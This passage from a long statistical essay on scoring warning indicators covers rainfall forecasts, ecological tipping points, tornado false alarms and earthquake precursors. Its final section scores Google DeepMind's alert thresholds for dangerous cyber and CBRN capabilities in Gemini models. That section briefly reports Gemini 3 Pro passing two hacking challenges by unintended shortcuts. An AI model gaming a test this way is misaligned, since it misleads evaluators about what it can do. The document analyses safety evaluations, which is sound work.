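This doesn't solve the problem when the analyst makes events rarer by redefining them. Forecasting any rain and forecasting a downpour are different tasks, so H and F change along with the base rate. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) studied 6,266 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As in Stephenson's slides, the hit rate shrank towards zero for heavier rain, and the team knew of no weather forecasting system whose hit rate had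 been shown to level off above zero.

Suppose a forecaster issues exactly as many alarms as there are events. With base rate b and hit rate H, the false alarm rate F is then b(1 − H)/(1 − b), which is smaller than b/(1 − b) and so becomes tiny for rare events. If H shrinks more slowly than b as events become rarer, F becomes negligible beside H, and the Peirce score, H − F, is almost equal to the hit rate. The Heidke score equals the Peirce score for this forecaster, and the Gilbert score approaches H/(2 − H), which is roughly half the hit rate when H is small. All three scores therefore fall to zero as the hit rate does.

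The next table shows an invented forecaster of this kind, whose hit rate is the fifth root of the base rate.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Hits as a multiple of chance | Peirce score | Gilbert score | Odds ratio | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 40 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 108 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 251 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 447 | 0.68 |

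As events become rarer, the forecaster appears to get much worse when measured by the Peirce score but better when measured by the odds ratio. Stephenson and colleagues warn that scores which fall towards zero for rare events, as the Peirce score does, give the misleading impression that nobody can forecast such events skilfully.

The last column, which Ferro and Stephenson proposed, changes much less. Its formula is

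$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\log F - \log H}{\log F + \log H}.$$

The logarithms measure how fast the hit rate H falls relative to the false alarm rate F. If H equals F raised to the power *s*, the index is (1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). Random alarms have H = F, so *s* is one and the index is zero. If H is the fifth root of F, the index is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, the value that the index approaches in the table. The index for the Eskdalemuir forecasts also settles near two thirds for heavy rain.

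A second version, the symmetric extremal dependence index, gives the same result if the analyst swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

$$\text{SEDI} = \frac{\log F - \log H - \log(1-F) + \log(1-H)}{\log F + \log H + \log(1-F) + \log(1-H)}.$$

The EDI and SEDI both improve on the score that Stephenson and colleagues proposed in 2008, which did not account for false alarms and so gave a perfect 1 to an alarm that was always on. But the EDI is still 1 for any indicator that misses no events, even if its alarm is on in 99 per cent of quiet periods. The SEDI is undefined when any cell of the table is empty, which happens often when there are few events. With three hits in 12 events at a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the EDI is 0.68 with a standard error of about 0.10.

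Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating either index only after adjusting the alarm threshold so that there are as many alarms as events. The indicator with H = 0.8 and F = 0.05 has an EDI of 0.86 at every base rate, even when 98 per cent of its alarms are false. The indices are useful for comparing forecasting systems, but someone who hears an alarm still needs Bayes' rule to work out how likely the event is.

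### When an alarm is worth obeying

Stephenson points out that a forecast with significant skill may have no value to a particular user. Value depends on what the user can do about the event and how much that costs.

Suppose that acting on an alarm costs *C* and avoids a loss *L* if the event comes. If the event has probability *p*, acting avoids an average loss of *pL*, so it is worthwhile when

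$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

In the cost-loss rule, *L* is only the part of the loss that acting prevents. If precautions save half the property at risk, the probability needed to justify them is twice what it would be if they saved all of it.

For example, a fruit grower might have a frost alarm with a false alarm ratio of 95 per cent. Frost damages the crop on 0.5 per cent of nights overall and on 5 per cent of nights with an alarm. The damage costs £50,000, and the grower can prevent it by lighting heaters, for £1,000 a night, or by hiring helicopters to mix the air, for £5,000.

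| Response | C/L | Cost over 100 alarms | Loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | 2% | £100,000 | £250,000 | gain of £150,000 |
| Helicopters | 10% | £500,000 | £250,000 | loss of £250,000 |

A grower who owns heaters should light them when the alarm sounds, even though 19 out of 20 alarms are false, but a grower who can only hire helicopters should ignore it. The alarm is useful to the grower with heaters because lighting them every night would cost £1,000 to avoid an average loss of £250.

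An indicator is useful to a user only if the user's C/L lies between the probability of an event without an alarm and its probability after one. For the indicator with H = 0.8 and F = 0.05, at a base rate of 1 per cent, those limits are 0.2 and 14 per cent. A user with a ratio of 0.1 per cent should always take precautions, and one with a ratio of 20 per cent should never take them. The indicator would not change either user's decision, even though its Peirce score is 0.75.

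The best threshold also depends on costs. In the invented record of 100 months and ten events, the high threshold gives 6 alarm months and 7 misses, the middle one 20 alarm months and 4 misses, and the low one 40 alarm months and 2 misses. If acting for a month costs 1 unit and prevents the whole loss, *L*, the total cost is the number of alarm months plus *L* for each miss.

| Policy | L = 3 | L = 6 | L = 12 | L = 50 |
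|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 30 | 60 | 120 | 500 |
| High threshold | **27** | 48 | 90 | 356 |
| Middle threshold | 32 | **44** | 68 | 220 |
| Low threshold | 46 | 52 | **64** | 140 |
| Always act | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

The readings are the same in every column, but the best policy (in bold) changes from a strict threshold to a permanent alarm as the loss grows. On a smooth ROC curve, the cheapest threshold is where the slope equals

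$$\frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C}{L-C}.$$

The indicator's skill determines the shape of the curve, and the base rate and costs determine which point on it to use. The Peirce score is highest where the curve's slope is one, but that point is the cheapest only if C/L equals the base rate. In the invented record, the two are equal when C/L is 10 per cent, or L = 10. The middle and low thresholds then both cost 60 units, and they also tie on the Peirce score.

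### Warnings before ecological collapse

Some ecologists hope to predict the collapse of fisheries, lakes and other ecosystems from a pattern called critical slowing down. As a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The variance of its fluctuations may then rise, and each measurement may resemble the previous one more closely.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, objected that researchers had mostly tested early warning signals on systems already known to be approaching a transition, so hardly anyone had measured the false alarms. They estimated the rates of both false alarms and missed transitions using three data series: a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, a laboratory population of water fleas, and a record of deuterium in Antarctic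 ice.

1. Fit two models to each series, one of a stable system and one of a system whose recovery is steadily weakening.
2. Simulate 500 new series from each fitted model.
3. Calculate the warning indicator for all 1,000 series.
4. For each possible threshold, count the alarms in the weakening systems as hits and those in the stable systems as false alarms.

One indicator was a rising trend in variance, measured in a moving window half as long as the series. The other was a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the weakening and stable models fit the data.

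| Data | Samples | False alarm rate at 90% detection: variance | False alarm rate at 90% detection: likelihood | Hit rate at 5% false alarms: variance | Hit rate at 5% false alarms: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

When the variance indicator was set to detect 90 per cent of the approaching transitions, it also gave false alarms in about half to nine tenths of the stable systems. For the water fleas and the ice, it did little or no better than chance. A stable system can also show a strong trend by luck. In one simulation, the similarity between successive measurements rose over time with a rank correlation of 0.7.

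The likelihood ratio did much better on the ice record, with no errors in 500 simulations of each kind. For the simulated population, the better indicator depends on the threshold. The two indicators perform about equally well at 90 per cent detection, but the likelihood ratio detects more than twice as many transitions when false alarms must stay at 5 per cent. An analyst therefore has to know the costs of misses and false alarms before choosing between them.

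Boettiger and Hastings also criticise setting the false alarm rate at 5 per cent simply because that is the usual significance level. They call this practice perilous here because it treats a false alarm as worse than an unpredicted catastrophe.

Half of the simulated systems were approaching a transition, a far higher share than a monitoring programme is likely to encounter. For the water fleas, the likelihood ratio had a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.35. If only 1 per cent of systems were approaching a transition, 2.5 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

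The study describes its results as a best case because the simulated systems obeyed the assumptions behind the indicators, which real systems may not do. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews models in which variance falls before a population collapses, and others in which variance and similarity both rise even though there is no tipping point. Longer records would reduce errors from noisy data, but not errors from a system that doesn't fit the indicator's assumptions.

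### Do people stop responding after false alarms?

The cost-loss calculations assume that users respond to every alarm in the same way. If false alarms make people less willing to respond, a lower threshold could catch more events and still protect fewer people. In the invented record, moving from the middle to the low threshold raises hits from six to eight. If 80 per cent of people respond at the middle threshold, the low threshold protects fewer people once the share responding drops below 60 per cent.

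Tornado warnings provide most of the evidence, since about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The effect was about as large as that of warning lead times. They inferred that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to issue fewer false alarms.

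That is indirect evidence, because casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) instead surveyed people within a month of a warning about what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action (p = 0.003), after allowing for factors such as age, family plans and the number of tornadoes.

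The same survey makes it harder to explain the result as a loss of trust. Almost 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two out of ten, although the official ratio was above 50 per cent in most areas. Once the analysis included the other factors, the official ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were. False alarms might affect people who don't keep count of them, or the counties might differ in some way the survey didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the finding.

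A larger study did not reproduce that result. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted protective action. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to act. However, about 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every warning in the preceding five years had been false. Some of those ratios may be based on only a few warnings, which would make them noisy and could hide a real effect.

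Other results that Lim and colleagues review are also mixed. In one study, false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced people's trust in the Weather Service and their intention to respond. In a study of winter weather warnings, lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly change whether people followed the warnings.

One resident's account shows how the effect could work. After repeated false alarms from the evacuation siren in the town of Carnation, she told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real before reacting, though she thought waiting was probably a mistake. A survey that records only whether people acted might miss this kind of delay, which could be dangerous when a warning gives only minutes.

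The casualty data and the survey by Trainor and colleagues make it plausible that false alarms reduce response, but the conflicting results leave the size of the effect uncertain. None of these tornado studies varied the false alarm ratio at random, so differences between places could account for some or all of the association. An agency choosing a threshold would have to test whether its choice still holds if false alarms reduce response a lot, a little or not at all.

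## How do selection and reporting distort hits and false alarms?

Every score so far is calculated from the four counts in the table. Those counts depend on which cases somebody chose to study and what people wrote down about them. An indicator with no skill can score well if its failures were less likely to be recorded than its successes.

### Studying only systems that collapsed

Ecologists can rarely make a lake or a coral reef collapse to see whether a warning comes first, so they often use historical records of systems that did collapse. A sample chosen this way gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate, because it contains no systems that stayed stable.

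*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that rising variability in financial markets came before every known crash, a hit rate of 100 per cent. The study also examined less famous booms and found seven strong rises in variability that no crash followed, false alarms that it would have missed by looking only at crashes.

Boettiger and Hastings, whose simulations of ecological warning signs produced the high false alarm rates described earlier, found that even the hits in such a sample can mislead. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), they simulated a population that has two stable states and can fall from one to the other purely by chance. Its environment does not deteriorate, so there is no approaching tipping point to detect. The procedure was roughly as follows.

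1. Simulate the population 20,000 times.
2. Keep only the runs in which it happened to collapse.
3. Calculate the variance, and the similarity between successive measurements (the autocorrelation), in a window that slides along the data leading up to each collapse.
4. Measure how steadily each indicator rises, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a constant rise and −1 for a constant fall.
5. Compare the results with those for all the runs.

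In the collapsed runs, the correlations were shifted towards positive values, which ecologists take as a warning. Boettiger and Hastings show the results as histograms and do not give a percentage of false signals. Any such percentage would depend on how strong a trend must be to count as an alarm.

The trend appears because a stable population, which tends to return to its normal level, collapses by chance only after an unusual run of bad luck. During that run, the population keeps moving in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and gets further from its normal level than usual, which raises the variance.

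These runs are rare but fast. If σ is the strength of the random noise, the average wait for a deviation of size *L* grows roughly as exp(*L*²/σ²), while the duration of the final move from the normal level to *L* grows only as log(*L*/σ). Going from *L* = 2σ to *L* = 4σ therefore multiplies the wait by about 160,000 but only doubles the duration of the move. A record that ends at the collapse typically shows a long quiet stretch and then a rapid move in one direction.

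The paper's title refers to a mistake about probability in court. Suppose one innocent person in 10,000 would match the evidence by chance, and the police find a suspect by searching a database of a million people. About 100 innocent people in the database would match. The prosecutor mistakenly argues that the suspect must be guilty because an innocent person is so unlikely to match. Similarly, a strong upward trend may be rare among stable systems in general but common among those that a researcher selected because they collapsed.

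In *prosecutors fallacy*, a post in his online notebook, Boettiger (2012) traces the idea to a remark about the past climate shifts that Dakos and colleagues analysed in 2008. He suspected that some shifts in such historical records might have happened by chance, which would make them poor benchmarks for warning signs.

J. M. Drake replied that the bias might be useful because it could help forecast chance collapses, which researchers had thought unpredictable. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested this on a system with only one stable state. They simulated a quantity that fluctuates around zero and kept the series that fell to −4 or below, about 3.6 standard deviations below zero. Variance and autocorrelation again tended to rise beforehand, although the system had no second state to collapse into. The same trend can therefore come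 before a collapse or before a large but temporary fluctuation.

Any warning from such a trend would also be as brief as the move that produces it, leaving a manager little time to respond. The bias appears only if measurements are frequent enough to capture the move, so it can't explain every rising trend in a sparse historical record.

The remedy is to include systems that did not collapse. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments, in which researchers choose the systems to study before they know the outcome. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* counts false positives as well as true ones. With a threshold of one standard deviation, warnings appeared up to 16 days before the collapse, but the false positive rate was above 50 per cent. With a threshold of two, the rate fell to about 10 per cent, and up to 65 per cent of the true signals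 were still detectable.

Historical or clinical records can also include cases in which the event did not occur. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* included patients who had no transition during the study. Since 32 per cent of patients had a transition to mania, a signal for mania is informative only if more than 32 per cent of the patients who showed it went on to have one.

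The control cases without a transition have to resemble the systems being monitored. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs without ever having a critical transition. A control group that left out such systems would understate the false alarm rate for anyone monitoring one.

### Signals that people report after the event

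Researchers can also start from an earthquake and search the preceding weeks for anything unusual. They report what they find as a precursor, but usually don't publish a paper if they find nothing. Nobody searches the weeks before a day without an earthquake. The published record therefore includes hits but leaves out most false alarms and misses.

In the invented record of 100 months, the indicator had six hits, 14 false alarms and four misses. If six people each published one hit and nobody published anything else, the literature would contain six successes and no failures. With the same selective publication, alarms in 20 random months would produce about two successes and no failures.

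Reports of strange animal behaviour before earthquakes are especially prone to this problem, because most owners don't record their animals' restless nights. *Can Animals Predict Earthquakes?* (Woith, Petersen and colleagues, 2018) reviews the subject. A later study by Wikelski and co-authors used sensors on animals rather than memory. In Scientific American's *Do Animals Really Anticipate Earthquakes?*, the geologist Bohon asks whether those animals were ever unusually active without an earthquake following, and notes that "my cat also acts crazy if somebody uses the can opener". Researchers can answer her question with sensors if they keep recording when no earthquake follows, but no one can now recover that information for older anecdotes.

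Signs of selective reporting are easier to measure in studies of radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground. *Radon earthquake precursor* (2015) reviewed more than 100 publications that reported radon anomalies before earthquakes. Series longer than five years had less than one reported precursor per year, with an extreme of one anomaly in 18 years. The rates between one and more than ten per year came from series shorter than three years. Nearly half of all the series contained exactly one anomaly, regardless of length.

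That last figure is hard to explain if the publications were a fair sample. Suppose anomalies occur at random at a steady rate, with an average of λ in a series. The probability of exactly one is

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda},$$

which is never more than 37 per cent, the value it reaches when λ is one. Mixing series of different lengths and rates can't raise the share above 37 per cent. But it could easily reach 50 per cent if researchers left series with no anomaly unpublished. If they also tended to publish the stretch of data around the anomaly, the share would stay high whatever the length of the series. The apparent rate would then depend mainly on where the researcher cut the data, since one anomaly is two per year in a six-month series and 0.06 per year in an 18-year one.

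The review concludes that earthquake processes probably cause some radon anomalies, but that anomalies with other causes can look very similar, so only a fraction of the reported precursors are likely to be real. In *Radon bursts*, Woith (2022) lists heavy rain, changing lake levels and drilling among the other causes, and adopts the working hypothesis that researchers can't tell a spike's origin from its shape and duration. If so, they can't remove false alarms by inspecting each anomaly, and have to count how many anomalies occur without an earthquake.

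A 2021 special issue of a physics journal collected claims about earthquake precursors other than earthquakes themselves, such as radon, electric fields and infrared radiation measured by satellite. Mignan, Ouillon and colleagues (2021) closed the issue with a critical review, *Global Earthquake Forecasting System (GEFS)*, and judged that most of the issue's papers, taken individually, did not provide strong enough evidence. The 12 studies they assessed can be grouped by how their earthquakes were chosen.

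| How the study chose its earthquakes | Studies | Precursor reported | No performance measure | Tested on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to seven selected cases | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Systematic search | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

All six studies of selected cases reported a precursor, while two of the six systematic studies found nothing significant. With only 12 studies, a split this uneven in that direction would occur by chance 23 per cent of the time, so the difference is weak evidence on its own. The larger problem is that five of the six studies of selected cases included no measure of performance for judging their claims.

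One of the two negative results came from a search of satellite radio data around some 1,000 earthquakes, which found no robust precursor. The only study that tested its method on separate data examined electric signals in the ground in Taiwan. Mignan and colleagues consider it among the most encouraging, though the study did not estimate how much the signals would add to a forecast based on earthquake clustering.

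Two studies in the issue show how a false alarm can be reclassified or go uncounted. One reported unusual infrared radiation before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy. The method had also picked up a large anomaly in 2008, which the author treated as a false alarm but suggested might be linked to a change in minor earthquakes. Counting such changes as events can turn almost any false alarm into a hit. The other study measured ground tilt and found anomalies before 95 of 182 earthquakes above magnitude 7. That 52 per cent hit rate would show no skill if the warning windows covered 52 per cent of the time.

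Another paper listed 17 precursors that researchers had claimed for the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China. Whether 17 is more than chance would produce depends on how many signals the researchers examined. If each signal looked anomalous in a tenth of all comparable periods, 170 signals would produce about 17 such precursors by chance. Mignan and colleagues warn against treating the number of publications about a precursor as evidence that it is real.

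One recommended remedy is to include every earthquake above a fixed magnitude in a fixed region and period, and to identify anomalies without looking at the earthquake catalogue. Another is to examine how the signal behaves when there are no earthquakes. These remedies work if somebody kept the complete measurements. The best safeguard is to register a test in advance, so that the failures are on record too.

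### Alarms with disputed wording or dates

Even a complete list of alarms can give two different tables if people disagree about what an alarm predicted or when it began. This is why Zechar and Zhuang got two such different gambling scores for the Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP) algorithm. Four of its 29 alarms account for the whole difference.

| Alarm | What is disputed | Credits, loose reading | Credits, strict reading |
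|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Japan, 2003 | The developers first presented it as a success for an earlier earthquake, without stating a duration or magnitude range | +2.43 | left out |
| 2, California, 2003 | The memo gave no explicit time window and did not define the target earthquake | +43.07 | left out |
| 5, Italy, 2004 | An earthquake measured 5.7 on one magnitude scale but 5.2 on the scale named in the alarm, which required 5.5 | +4.69 | −1.00 |
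| 10, Japan, 2005 | Late catalogue data delayed the alarm until after the earthquake | +37.38 | left out |
| The other 25 alarms | Nothing | −3.15 | −3.15 |
| Total | | +84.42 | −4.15 |

Alarms 2 and 10 account for 91 per cent of the gap between the two totals. Accepting either one as a hit would raise the strict total above +33. Zechar and Zhuang also simulated forecasters who bet according to the reference model's probabilities. Fewer than 0.009 per cent of the simulations beat RTP's score under the loose reading, but nearly 94 per cent did under the strict one.

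A simple count of successes shows the same reversal, though less sharply. Under the reference model, 2.3 of the 29 alarms would succeed by chance on average. The loose reading counts six successes, and chance would produce at least that many about 2 per cent of the time. The strict reading leaves 26 alarms and counts two successes, compared with 1.95 expected by chance. The gambling score exaggerates the contrast because it heavily rewards hits at long odds, and two of the disputed alarms had reference probabilities below 3 per cent.

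The case against Alarm 10 is the clearest because nobody received a warning before the earthquake. The alarm can't count as a successful prediction, even if the algorithm would have issued it in time with prompt data. Alarm 2 is harder to judge because its developers did send colleagues a memo months before the San Simeon earthquake of December 2003. But the memo used phrases such as "preparing for a major earthquake" and gave no time limit or minimum magnitude. The earthquake struck 231 days after the start of the period that Zechar and Zhuang list for the alarm, so a 180-day window would have made it a false alarm. Without an explicit window, an analyst has to choose one knowing the outcome.

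For an existing record, the honest course is to publish both results and explain each disputed case, as Zechar and Zhuang did. Readers can then see that the evidence for skill depends on the disputed alarms, even if they can't tell which reading is right. For future records, Zechar and Zhuang recommend precise statements that observers could prove wrong, and suggest adding RTP to an automated testing centre. Such centres run each forecaster's code and do not allow changes to the code or its settings during the experiment.

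### Events that are easier to notice during an alarm

Many kinds of event enter the record only if somebody notices and reports them, and people may look harder during an alarm. For example, a weak tornado in open country might be more likely to be recorded if a warning has sent spotters out to look for it.

Suppose alarms cover half the time and 20 of 40 events occur during them, so the alarms have no skill. Observers record 80 per cent of the events that occur during alarms but only 40 per cent of the others.

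| | What happened | What observers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Events during alarms | 20 | 16 |
| Events outside alarms | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Alarm fraction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hit rate minus alarm fraction | 0 | 0.17 |

The indicator now seems to catch two thirds of events because the record omits 12 misses but only four hits. Some correct alarms may also be counted as false because the events they predicted are among those four omitted hits, so the false alarm ratio can get worse while the hit rate improves.

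A significance test does not protect against this. For 16 hits out of 24, the binomial test gives p = 0.076. With the same bias, a record twice as long would have 32 hits out of 48, giving p of about 0.015, and one ten times as long would have 160 out of 240, giving p below one in a million. More data reduces the role of luck but leaves the bias unchanged, so the wrong conclusion looks better supported.

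The size of the bias depends only on how the two recording rates compare. If *r*₁ is the share of events recorded during alarms and *r*₀ the share recorded at other times, then

$$\frac{\text{recorded hits}}{\text{recorded misses}} = \frac{r_1}{r_0} \times \frac{\text{true hits}}{\text{true misses}}.$$

In the example, *r*₁/*r*₀ is two, so one hit per miss becomes two hits per miss. If observers missed 60 per cent of events at all times, the ratio would be one and the hit rate would be correct on average, though less precise.

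An analyst can turn the formula round and ask how uneven the recording would have to be to explain an apparently good result. For alarms without skill, the expected ratio of hits to misses is τ/(1 − τ), so the required unevenness is

$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} = \frac{H/(1-H)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}.$$

The indicator in the record of 100 months has H = 0.6 and τ = 0.2, which gives 1.5/0.25 = 6. To explain this result by uneven recording alone, observers would have to be six times as likely to record an event during an alarm as at other times, which may be implausible. For the 16 hits out of 24, the ratio is only two, so a modest difference in attention could explain them.

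It is better to record events by a method that works the same way whether or not an alarm is on. Seismometers record sizeable earthquakes this way. If the record depends on people, the analyst can include only events too severe to overlook, though this leaves fewer events. An alarm also can't change the behaviour of observers who don't know about it.

A second, independent list of events can help estimate the recording rates. Suppose hospital records list ten events that occurred during alarms, and eight of these are also in the original record. They also list ten events from other times, four of which are in the original. The estimated recording rates are then 80 and 40 per cent. Dividing 16 by 0.8 and 8 by 0.4 gives 20 events in each group, which restores the correct hit rate of 0.50. This works only if an event's chance of being in one list doesn't depend on whether it is in the other.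 If both lists miss the same minor events, the correction will be too small.

Records of AI incidents, which rely heavily on what people notice and choose to report, face the same difficulty.

### Alarms that prevent the event

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* describes warning signs as giving managers a chance to avert a collapse. If they succeed, the collapse never happens and the alarm counts as false. This problem can arise whenever people have some control over the outcome, as a central bank may have over a currency crisis. Earthquake and tornado alarms don't have it, because no one can stop the event.

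Suppose somebody acts on every alarm in the 100-month record, and this prevents some or all of the events that would have followed.

| | No action | Action prevents half | Action prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Misses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct silences | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 |
| False alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Peirce score | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.21 |

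The indicator's readings are the same in each column, yet its score gets worse as it becomes more useful. When the action always works, the indicator looks worse than guessing. If action prevents a share *s* of the events that alarms would have caught, the measured hit rate is

$$H' = \frac{H(1-s)}{1-sH}.$$

In this example, H′ falls to 0.2, the alarm fraction, when *s* reaches five sixths. An analyst would then conclude that the indicator had no skill, although it had allowed people to prevent five of the ten events.

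Conversely, if investors sell a currency because of a warning, they may bring on the crisis and turn what would have been a false alarm into a hit.

The true score can't be recovered from the table alone, because the table records prevented events and ordinary false alarms the same way. Records of which alarms people acted on can narrow the range of possible scores. Suppose people acted on only eight of the 17 false alarms in the middle column. Then at most eight events were prevented, and the true hit rate lies between 3/7 (0.43) and 11/15 (0.73), so the indicator could be mediocre or good. Dropping every alarm that people acted on would not solve the problem, because they probably acted on the most alarming cases.

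An experiment could solve this problem in principle. An agency could ignore a random half of the alarms, count how often events followed, and use that rate to estimate what would have happened after the other half had it not acted. This might be acceptable for minor events, but few people would agree to ignore alarms about deaths or the collapse of a fishery.

When people can prevent a severe event, counts of hits and false alarms can't show whether a false alarm was a mistake or a warning that worked. Someone can therefore defend a worthless indicator by claiming that each false alarm averted a disaster.

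## Can alert thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities be scored?

Developers of advanced AI systems have begun to use leading indicators too. They test new models for dangerous skills, and some set an alert threshold, a test result just below a danger level, to warn that a model may soon reach it. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has published enough results since 2025 for outsiders to compile a small record of alerts and outcomes.

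### How the alerts work

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels. To set one, the company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and identifies the minimum capability this would take. The definition doesn't take safeguards into account, so a model can be at the level even if its safeguards would stop anyone from misusing it.

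The company runs "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to having dangerous capabilities. These include multiple-choice questions, hacking challenges and sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The alert threshold may combine these results with expert judgement. When a model reaches the threshold, the company examines the risk more closely and usually adds safeguards.

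The warning window has no fixed length. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, though the framework's glossary gives the period as "the foreseeable future". As with the currency indicators, one false alarm can't refute a claim about what "may" happen.

Google DeepMind makes a stronger claim about what the absence of an alert means. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. The assumption would be false if even one such model reached that level.

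### The record from 2.5 Pro to Argon

The alerts so far concern two domains, cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). A model reaches the critical level for cybersecurity when it can help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

| Model | Model card | Cyber alert | Cyber level | CBRN alert | CBRN level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
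| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | On | Not reached | Off | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | On | Not reached | On | Undecided, later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | On | Not reached | Off | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | On | Not reached | Off | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | On | Not reached | On | Not reached |
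| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | | Disputed wording | | Disputed wording |

The dates are the latest updates listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so some alerts may have been public earlier. The table leaves out other models in the smaller, cheaper Flash line, some of which relied on another model's tests. For instance, the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the results for 3 Pro because 3 Flash is less capable.

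Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cyber tests. An older set of challenges tests single skills, such as writing an attack on a known software flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in this set, up from 6 for the 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. A newer set simulates attacks with several stages, and the model solved none of its 13 challenges from end to end. The company concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

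Both figures are less certain than they appear. A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and the number of attempts ranged from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the difficulty. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 10 per cent chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 200. On two of its 11 challenges, 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut, and experts counted them because they judged the model probably capable of the intended solution. If the 13 challenges in the newer set were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete a fifth of such attacks would still fail all 13 about one time in 18.

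The CBRN alert was first triggered in August 2025. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind judged that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios to reach the alert threshold, and that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. By November, the company had decided that the model had not. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not trigger the alert, but 3.7 Flash did.

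Argon is harder to enter in the table. The summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, states that the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyber and for biological information. "Approaching" a level is weaker than reaching it and close to what an alert already means, so a strict reader would record two more alerts and no event.

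Mowshowitz interprets the finding as Argon's capabilities "potentially crossing key thresholds". The company has a set phrase for a model that may already be at a critical level, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", but the quoted passage doesn't use it. The literal wording favours the strict reading but doesn't settle whether the model had reached either level.

### The same alerts as false alarms and as hits

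Seven alerts came before Argon, counting each model and domain separately. The five in cyber came 15.5, 14.4, 10.8, 7.8 and 2 months before Argon's model card, and the two in CBRN came 14.4 and 2 months before it. Their score depends on the length of the warning window and how the analyst interprets the Argon report.

| Warning window | If Argon reached both levels | If Argon reached neither |
|---|---|---|
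| 6 months | 2 hits, 5 false alarms | 5 false alarms, 2 windows still open |
| 12 months | 4 hits, 3 false alarms | 3 false alarms, 4 windows still open |
| 18 months | 7 hits, no false alarms | 7 windows still open |

Extending the window from 6 to 18 months lowers the false alarm ratio from 0.71 to zero on the generous reading. There are no hits on the strict reading, but an 18-month window also leaves no false alarms, because none of the seven windows had closed by October 2026.

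A window that ends at the next assessment is closest to the company's definition. With that window, the first four cyber alerts in the table were all false alarms, because the next model listed after each one did not reach the level. Only the alert for 3.7 Flash is still in dispute.

If a company defends an early alert by pointing to a model released more than a year later, it is using a longer window and has to score the alert against the chance baseline for that window. This holds even though the alerts were meant to gain time for safeguards, which may make it seem harsh to call the earlier ones false alarms. The cyber alert was on for every model in the table before Argon, so it was a permanent alarm if it also stayed on between those models.

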